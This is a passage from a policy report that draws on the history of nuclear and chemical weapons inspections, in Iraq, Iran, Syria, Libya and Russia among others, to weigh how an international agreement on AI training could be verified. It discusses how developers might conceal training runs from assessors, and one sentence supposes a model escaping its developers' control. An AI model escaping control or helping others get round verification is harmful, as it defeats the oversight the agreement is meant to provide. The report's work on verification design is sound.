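Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much uranium-235 had gone in and come out. Their first calculation showed an apparent gap large enough to matter. Much of the missing uranium-235 could have been in the plant's waste, which the operators had measured poorly. After examining more records, taking more measurements and interviewing former staff, the IAEA reported in September 1993 that it had found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete.

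That took nearly two years, and a full assurance about the whole country took until about 2010. Although South Africa had opened its sites and records, the inspectors could not prove that nothing was missing. They could only look in enough places and explain enough discrepancies to make a hidden stock implausible. An AI company asked to account for years of training runs would face the same difficulty, especially if it had kept its records for engineers rather than inspectors.

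### Wider powers for inspectors

The Board began with the mandate, reaffirming in February 1992 that the IAEA could demand special inspections and use outside information, including intelligence from member states. It also changed when a state has to report a new facility. Under the old rule, known as Code 3.1, a state normally sent the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build an entire plant before telling the IAEA. The modified rule requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. In 1995 the Board confirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

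Environmental sampling came next. Enriching or separating nuclear material releases microscopic particles that settle on walls, floors and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has a different mix of isotopes from natural uranium, and false records cannot change that. Cleaning a site makes detection harder but seldom removes every particle.

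Both measures used powers that the IAEA already had. Wider access needed a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material: research on the nuclear fuel cycle, uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to check these declarations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They may also ask to take samples at a place the state has not declared. Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to either describe the Tuwaitha buildings that its calutron scientists used or make a false declaration.

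The IAEA then evaluates the state as a whole. Analysts compare its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and scientific publications to judge whether the nuclear programme makes sense. They would question, for example, why a country buys more uranium than its reactors can use. If the state has an Additional Protocol in force and the analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA draws its "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It has drawn this conclusion for a little over 70 states in recent years. For a state without an Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use, which means it has not established that the state's declarations are complete.

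### Syria

Syria never accepted an Additional Protocol. It declared a small research reactor near Damascus but not a much larger one at Dair Alzour. Israel discovered the larger one and bombed it in September 2007. By the time IAEA inspectors first visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further access, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Its Board found Syria in breach and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

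The case made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024, the IAEA took samples at three related locations. At one of them, inspectors found many particles of natural uranium, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). President Assad fell from power that December, and his successors opened the remaining sites. On 17 July 2026, they told the IAEA about a store of uranium it had not known of (Associated Press, 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

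Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so Syria had hidden about seven significant quantities. The agency confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor and that Syria should also have declared a fuel plant and a fuel store. Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type that produces weapons material efficiently (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September the Board took the case off its regular agenda. Britain's representative welcomed this but asked where the material had come from and urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

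Confirmation came nineteen years after the bombing. Intelligence found the reactor, sampling supported the suspicion, and a change of government led to the proof. No technical method had found the 73 tonnes before Syrian officials told inspectors where to go.

### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that the country was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz the following February and found an enrichment plant designed for some 50,000 centrifuges. Under the old version of Code 3.1, Iran did not yet have to report a plant with no nuclear material in it. But Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and used some of it in experiments. The IAEA concluded that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and Security Council sanctions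 followed.

Iran concealed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, until 2009, when Western intelligence agencies exposed it (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). Iran had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. It applied the protocol again from January 2016, after its nuclear deal with six world powers, until February 2021.

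During the second period, the IAEA investigated four places that Iran had never declared. Israel had obtained an archive of Iranian documents in 2018, which helped the agency to identify them. The quarterly report of February 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sets out what inspectors found:

- **Varamin** was a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples taken in August 2020 still contained particles of processed uranium.
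- **Turquzabad** was a store for containers of nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment. Satellite images showed workers scraping the ground from November 2018. Inspectors found several types of uranium particle there the following February, and Varamin's known activities could not explain all of them.
- **Marivan** was a site for explosives tests, where inspectors also found particles in 2020.
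- **Lavisan-Shian** was a place where, in the IAEA's assessment, Iran had drilled a disc of uranium metal. Iran had levelled it so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the inspectors saw no point in going back.

Material accounting also helped reveal undeclared activities in Iran. Iran had declared how much uranium was in waste from 1990s experiments at a Tehran laboratory. It later dissolved the waste at another plant, where inspectors verified 302.7 kg of uranium in March 2022, less than Iran had declared. Iran corrected the plant's records, which moved the discrepancy back to the laboratory's, where measurement error could not explain it. Albright and colleagues report that the experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. The IAEA thinks some of it went to Lavisan-Shian, but cannot tell whether the rest was used up, mixed with declared stock or hidden.

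In May 2025 the agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran, which had maintained the previous year that it had declared everything, answered that its security services had found signs that sabotage had contaminated the sites. On 12 June, more than twenty years after the work at Varamin had ended, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

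Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the same day, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. That morning Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, and the inspection never took place. By November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared this plant rather than omitting it, but inspectors cannot verify the declaration without access.

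Inspectors have also lost track of material they had once measured. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In February, the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images do not show what the vehicles carried. A second war began on 28 February. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press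 TV.

### What the wider powers caught

The Additional Protocol has exposed omissions in states that accepted it. The clearest example is South Korea, which disclosed in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, that scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers four years earlier, some of it to 77 per cent. The quantity had no military value, and a bookkeeping check would never have revealed it. In Iran, complementary access let inspectors take the samples at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad.

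Almost every major discovery followed an outside tip. Defectors and American intelligence pointed to Iraq's calutrons, an opposition group revealed Natanz, and Israel found the Syrian reactor and the Iranian archive. North Korea is the main exception, since the inspectors' own samples disproved its account. Even there, inspectors relied on American satellite images to decide which sites to ask for. Sampling is very good for testing a suspicion about a particular building, but much less useful for deciding which building in a country to inspect.

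In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed this record alongside those of the US–Soviet arms treaties and the nuclear test bans. He found that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure.

That record is encouraging, but it overstates how well the protocol works. States choose whether to accept it, and those with most to hide have tended to refuse or abandon it. Syria never joined, and Iran left twice. The low failure rate among the remaining states partly reflects how few of them were trying to build a bomb. Any count of known failures also omits successful concealment. Baker's comparison does show that inspectors with wider powers found things the old system could not have found, but not how those powers would perform against a determined state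 that joined and stayed in.

### What would take the place of plutonium

Baker asked whether a similar system could verify rules on AI training. One of his examples is a rule that training must stop if a large model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators had overcome.

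He compared specialised AI chips to uranium, since both are hard to make and a serious programme needs a lot of them. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all already disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. He considered it essential to develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. He also considered it essential to set up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

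The nuclear comparison works well for counting chips but less well for finding out how they were used in the past, which an assessor needs to know to catch an undeclared training run. Inspectors could tell when North Korea had separated its plutonium because radioactive decay proceeds at a fixed rate that no laboratory can change. AI training leaves several kinds of trace, but none is quite so independent of the developer's control.

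Electricity use is the most physical sign of an undeclared training run. A large run draws a great deal of power for months, and a utility's meters would record it. But the same chips also draw power when they answer customers' questions, so a high bill shows that a data centre was busy without showing what it was doing. Electricity use also leaves no residue. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin some 17 years after the work there ended, but a chip that trained an undeclared model in March may look no different in April from one that ran a chatbot, so assessors would need a trustworthy record made at the time.

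A model's weights preserve some evidence of their history, since they result from particular data and a particular sequence of adjustments. An assessor might use a series of checkpoints to test whether a declared run produced a declared model. But the samples at Yongbyon revealed *undeclared* operations because several batches had left residue in the same equipment. In the earlier example, where a developer declares Alder and Birch but conceals Cedar, the Alder file will normally contain no trace of Cedar. It might if the developer had trained Alder on Cedar's output, but the assessor would then have to recognise the influence of a model it had never seen.

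Chip logs come closest to material accounting, because an assessor could use them to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Good logs would show how much chip time was unexplained, but not what it had produced. The samples from North Korea had roughly the opposite limitation, since they showed that there had been extra operations but not how much plutonium those had yielded. The logs would also come from software that the developer controlled, unless the agreement provided for independent hardware.

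A threshold for declaring training runs would also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, while a bomb always needs kilograms of plutonium. Baker therefore suggested updating the threshold. Material accounting also depends on the fact that uranium cannot be copied. Syria needed a building to hide 73 tonnes of it, but a developer can copy a finished model onto a few drives and leave the original in place.

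A developer may gain a lot by choosing which checkpoint of a model to present to assessors. The IAEA's record offers no guidance on how to stop this, because nuclear inspectors face no real equivalent. Grams of plutonium with the same composition are much alike, so a state gains little by choosing which ones to present.

The undeclared work also lasted about nine years in Iraq, 18 in Iran and three in North Korea before outsiders exposed it. In Gan's worked example of an AI pause, a country that starts a secret programme when the pause begins overtakes its rival in 12 months. An AI assessor that took as long as the IAEA would usually find such a programme too late.

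### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a September essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), says that writers who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two practices. The IAEA verifies *within* a state. It checks that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. Arms control is verification *between* states. The parties negotiate limits on each other and a procedure for checking them, and then each judges whether the other is complying. The procedure may be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or may rely on remote sensors, as in nuclear test monitoring.

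An agreement to halt AI training would need elements of both nuclear safeguards and arms control. Its declarations would resemble those made under safeguards, because most of the sites would be commercial data centres and the assessor would be comparing records with equipment. If the main parties were the United States and China, its politics would be more like those of arms control. Each country would treat every unexplained gap in the other's declarations as a possible threat, and would have its own intelligence service and means of responding, whatever an international board decided.

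How much the IAEA's experience can teach also depends on which states owed it a full account. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all did, because they joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states owe no such account, and even states without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for submarine fuel. The United States and the Soviet Union did inspect each other, but their treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which satellites can often photograph and inspectors can count. No nuclear-weapon state has given international inspectors a complete declaration of its nuclear material and let them search for what was missing. An AI agreement between the leading powers would require something close to that. Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons,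 and think ambitious technical proposals will have to contend with them.

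## Chemical weapons left out of declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer than any nuclear treaty to requiring the full account that an AI agreement would need from the leading powers. In force since 1997, it bans chemical weapons outright and places the same duties on all of its more than 190 members, including the United States, Russia and China. In July 2023 its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Less than three years later, OPCW inspectors in Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets that the country had never declared.

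### What members declare

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, with the type, quantity and location of each. It must also list any plant that has made such weapons since 1946, along with laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop them. A separate yearly declaration covers civilian factories that handle certain chemicals.

The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the state intends them for a permitted use and holds an amount suited to it. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but not in a bomb. Munitions designed to spread toxic chemicals count even when they are empty. An inspector can measure a tank of chlorine exactly and still not know whether the state should declare it as a weapon. An AI agreement that covered models according to their intended use would have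 the same difficulty, because one set of weights can serve many purposes.

Members may make limited amounts of the deadliest agents to test masks and antidotes, provided they declare the facility. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these agents a year for medical or other research unrelated to protection against chemical weapons does not have to declare its work.

Once a state has declared its weapons, inspectors visit the sites, count the munitions, take samples and seal the stores. They watch the state destroy the weapons and keep their own record of what has been destroyed. They also inspect a selection of the civilian plants that states have declared, about 240 a year before the pandemic. This work checks whether declarations are correct, but nearly all of it starts from what states have declared.

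### The unused right to inspect anywhere

The Convention also allows challenge inspections, which can test whether a declaration is complete. Any member may request one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject it as frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope.

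The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can keep the inspectors at the edge of the site while the two sides negotiate access, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. Inside, the state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to chemical weapons.

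No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would reveal which sites its intelligence had led it to suspect. If inspectors then found nothing, the suspected state could present the result as proof of innocence, and it might demand an inspection in return. In the inspection game, the probability of a challenge inspection has been zero for nearly 30 years. The right to request one can deter a state only if that state believes another member will eventually use it.

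A delay of 108 hours would also do more harm in an AI agreement than in a chemical weapons agreement, because a developer could copy a model elsewhere and wipe the original in an afternoon. Moving a store of shells past waiting inspectors is difficult, and cleaning up a chemical plant usually leaves traces.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to disarm Syria, which joined on 14 September. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, puts the number of declared locations at 26. Ships took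 the declared chemicals abroad in 2014, and contractors and governments there destroyed all of them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

This was a considerable achievement in the middle of a civil war. The inspectors had wider powers than usual. The Executive Council let them visit any site that a member identified as part of the programme, without anyone having to request a challenge inspection, and the Security Council ordered Syria to give them unfettered access.

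In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine gaps in what Syria had declared. Syria responded by repeatedly amending its declaration, including once to add a facility for producing the poison ricin. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, counts 20 amendments by October 2024 (Abdulghany, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). Each amendment acknowledged something Syria had previously left out.

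### What inspectors inferred under Assad

Under Assad, the team made progress mainly by finding contradictions between Syria's statements and documents, interviews and laboratory results. It found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria denied having made or handled any, and judged Syria's explanations implausible. Syria had declared that one plant had never produced chemical weapons, but in 2020 the team concluded that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there. Syria also said that it had converted some 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones before joining the Convention, but the team could not confirm this.

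The OPCW recorded these contradictions as outstanding issues. It eventually listed 26 and resolved seven. The OPCW says the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

Attacks during the war provided separate evidence of undeclared weapons. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria, in March 2017. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for another sarin attack days later, at Khan Shaykhun. The inquiry compared samples from that attack with a sarin ingredient that Syria had handed over in 2014, and found the same chemical markers in both. The declared ingredient therefore helped to link Syria to sarin it had not declared. An AI assessor might similarly use a declared model to recognise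 a related undeclared model, but only after somebody had released or used that model.

Those findings showed that the government still had sarin, but not whether it had kept some back in 2013 or made more later, or how much it had left. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the 2017 attacks and any weapons it still possessed, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights.

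### What inspectors could not find

In more than ten years of work while Assad was in power, the Declaration Assessment Team never found a hidden store of munitions. Its members knew that Syria's accounts were inconsistent, but they did not know where any missing weapons were or who held the records. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading expert, and formal consultations stopped for more than two years.

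In 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence of the 2018 chlorine attack at Douma. The OPCW had told Syria not to move the cylinders, but the strike hit a different site from the one where inspectors had last seen them.

Month after month, the OPCW reported that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. The evidence did not support a stronger conclusion, such as that Syria had hidden a particular stockpile. Abdulghany similarly distinguishes the inspectors' long-held suspicion from the material proof they lacked until 2026.

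### What new access revealed

Assad fell in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors in, and the OPCW soon had information that more than 100 locations beyond the declared 26 might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Its teams began visiting in March 2025. By May 2026 they had been to more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples, and the Syrian authorities had given them 37 boxes of documents.

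Inspectors found decaying barrels buried at one site. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from January 2026 contained a second one. Another finding had already alarmed the UK government, whose *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, refers to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a previously undeclared site.

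In August 2025, former weapons experts from the old programme also told inspectors about large containers for chemical ingredients and 75 gas cylinders at a location near Aleppo, none of which Syria had declared. The OPCW's February report says that when a team arrived there on 27 January 2026, after months of planning and security preparations, more than a dozen of the containers had been emptied and the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

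The report does not indicate that the new government was hiding a weapons programme. But even with a good tip and a cooperative host, the evidence did not survive five months. An AI assessor that learned of an undeclared model from a former employee would need to secure the servers much sooner, because deleting a model is easier than scrapping equipment.

Regional conflict delayed the work again in March, when the inspectors left Syria. They returned, and in early May a team went to several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, separate stores of chemicals and equipment, and thousands of pages of documents. According to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*, Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 munitions, along with raw ingredients for sarin. Abdulghany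 reports that the finds included hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had already linked to the government's sarin, and that the authorities had detained 18 suspects.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013 (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Syria's representative said that his government had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages.

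### From discovery to destruction

Syria amended its declaration again in June. It added a production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two sites where it was storing the finds. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, citing "a significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports.

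In August inspectors compared the stored munitions with the new declaration, found that they matched, and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Nakamitsu described the operation to the Security Council on 3 September, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

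On 24 November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members that a team had identified what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons earlier that month. She also said that she had agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The day before, the Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh had announced the destruction of a first chemical missile from Assad's stock under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

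These finds prove that the old declaration was incomplete, but they explain little about its largest gaps. The munitions that Syria declared in June were empty, whereas the outstanding issues also concern large quantities of chemical agents. Nobody has established whether the 42 bombs came from the 2,000 that Assad's government said it had converted. If they did, they would make up about 2 per cent of that total. In September, after the discoveries, the amendment and the first destruction, the number of unresolved issues was still 19.

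Some questions about Syria's declaration may never be resolved. In Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Katoub says he does not expect the declaration to become completely accurate. He partly blames Israeli air strikes on suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. Israel wanted to keep the sites' contents away from extremists, but the strikes may well have destroyed evidence along with weapons. The inquiry is also expensive. By May 2026 governments had given or pledged €64.3 million for the Syria missions, on top of more than €48 million for the original destruction effort.

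### Russia's objections

Russia, formerly Assad's main ally, disputes what the discoveries mean. In June its representative accused the OPCW of hurrying to assign blame without a proper investigation. In September he argued that the organisation had spent more than ten years politicising the Syrian case and dragging it out. He also doubted that the finds came from the former government, because armed groups had controlled much of the country and the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons, including at Marea in September 2015.

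Britain's representative called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, and France's said inspectors were only beginning to uncover the hidden programme.

OPCW investigators attributed the Marea attack to the Islamic State, so they have been willing to blame armed groups when the evidence supported it. Such groups are unlikely to be the source of all the munitions. The United States identified the bombs awaiting destruction as M4000s, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun, and such bombs must be dropped from aircraft. The Convention also requires a state to declare any chemical weapons in places under its control, whoever made them.

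Russia's argument about evidence is stronger. Seventeen months passed between Assad's fall and the May discoveries, and the missing cylinders show that some sites were poorly guarded. A court trying an individual official would want to know who made each item, who hid it and who could have reached it since.

Russia also objects to an October 2025 decision that lets inspectors and Syrian teams quickly destroy what they find without moving it, and calls the decision a dangerous precedent. The OPCW says its plans must preserve evidence of past attacks. Russia also complains that the Breath of Freedom Task Force, a Syrian-led group of countries supporting the search, has no OPCW mandate. Russia still joined the consensus in July to restore Syria's rights, and praised the new government's cooperation.

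### Libya's undeclared shells

Libya seemed a much easier case. Muammar Gaddafi renounced chemical weapons in December 2003. The following year, his government declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks. Western governments presented Libya as a model for other states.

Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. That November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons missing from his declaration, and in January 2012 inspectors confirmed several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Gaddafi had volunteered to disarm and had destroyed real weapons in front of inspectors, but routine inspections had not found the shells in Libya's seven years as a member. Libya finished destroying the newly declared munitions in early 2014.

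### Russia's stockpile and the Salisbury attack

Russia declared the largest stockpile of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of it. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

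British scientists identified the nerve agent as a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. The OPCW confirmed the identification and noted the sample's high purity, but did not determine where it came from. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

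Russia denies any part in the attack. Its officials have said it never had a programme called Novichok, and have suggested Britain or another Western country could have made the poison. They have also pointed to the OPCW's confirmation that Russia had destroyed its chemical weapons, but that confirmation covered only what Russia had declared.

If Britain is right, the attackers could have used an old undeclared stock or a fresh batch. Either would have been tiny compared with the declared 40,000 tonnes, since a few milligrams of a Novichok can kill. Inspectors could have accounted for every declared tonne without finding it. Brief fine-tuning could create a similar problem for an AI assessor.

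### What destroying a declared stockpile proves

Destroying declared weapons reduces the danger, and Assad could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes that left Syria in 2014. But their destruction is poor evidence about what else a state may have, because a state hiding weapons also has good reason to destroy those it has declared.

Suppose an observer thinks that there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is hiding part of its arsenal. Honest states always destroy what they declare, and dishonest ones do so 95 per cent of the time. Once the state has destroyed everything on its list, the chance that it is hiding something is

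(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.29.

The observer's suspicion has fallen only from 30 to 29 per cent. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that halts every declared model found to exceed a capability trigger. The halts may be valuable, but a developer with an undeclared model would have nearly as much reason to carry them out as one without.

Doubts about a declaration can also last for years without leading to a decision. The OPCW began questioning Syria's declaration in 2014 but took no action against Syria's membership rights until 2021, after investigators had blamed the government for chemical attacks. The unanswered questions alone had not led it to act. Under an AI agreement that worked the same way, a developer could continue training while the assessor waited for answers.

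## Military and classified programmes kept outside inspection

Syria and Libya broke the Chemical Weapons Convention by leaving weapons out of their declarations. Under an agreement that excludes military programmes, a state can lawfully leave such a programme undeclared, so an inspector who learns of it has no violation to report. The lack of a declaration is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, because compliant states may omit their military programmes too.

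Negotiators have accepted exclusions of this kind since at least 1963, often because a major party would not have signed without them. Governments have since written similar exclusions into laws and treaties on AI.

### Fuel for submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but not from powering a warship with a reactor. The IAEA's members therefore had to decide what inspectors should do about submarine fuel. VCDNP (2023), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes how a body called Committee 22 negotiated what became paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), working from a note by the agency's Director General.

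Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows. The state must:

- tell the IAEA about the activity, and make clear that it breaks no earlier promise to keep that material in peaceful use;
- make clear that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are off;
- agree an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
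- keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and of any exports;
- accept safeguards again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Inspectors lose access to the fuel but still know how much the state has withdrawn.

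No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Canada had planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Australia's reactors will arrive as sealed units, each containing enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs. China objects to the project at meetings of the IAEA Board. Britain replied for the three partners in September 2026 that the drafters of the treaty had foreseen naval reactors, and that the arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action" once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed on it (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The two sides had therefore not yet agreed, five years after the announcement. The partners also insist that states may negotiate such arrangements in confidence, so other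 governments cannot follow the talks on how much the inspectors will see.

Brazil has been discussing a similar arrangement with the IAEA since 2022, under a separate safeguards agreement that it shares with Argentina. It plans to enrich the uranium and make the fuel itself, so the negotiators have to settle whether the exclusion starts at the enrichment plant, at the fuel factory, or only when the fuel enters the submarine. The same problem would arise in an AI agreement, because a military exclusion could start with the base model, with its fine-tuning, or only with its use.

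Some people who do not object to Australia or Brazil using paragraph 14 still worry about other countries using it. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in future, which would give it a lawful reason to remove enriched uranium from inspection.

### Underground tests

In 1963, Moscow and Washington bargained over inspections for underground nuclear tests. Daley explains that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space from a distance. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in those three places but not underground, where verification needed inspectors on the ground.

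The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The two countries carried out more than 1,000 underground tests over the next three decades. In 1974 they agreed to limit each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit took legal effect only in 1990, after they had agreed how to measure explosions on each other's territory. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

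Exempting underground tests made sense in 1963 partly because the tests that the treaty banned caused most of the fallout, so moving a test underground removed most of that harm. A dangerous AI model is no less dangerous in a military data centre than in a company's. An agreement that halted commercial training and exempted military training would still reduce some risks, such as criminals misusing a public chatbot. It would do much less to stop a model from escaping its developers' control or helping one state attack another.

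### Army divisions under naval command

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The mandate for the talks excluded naval forces. Around the time of signing, the Soviet Union moved three motorised rifle divisions from its army to naval command as coastal defence troops. It then argued that the treaty's limits did not apply to the weapons of these divisions or of its naval infantry.

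The claim covered 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. Only their chain of command had changed. The tanks alone were about 7 per cent of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep.

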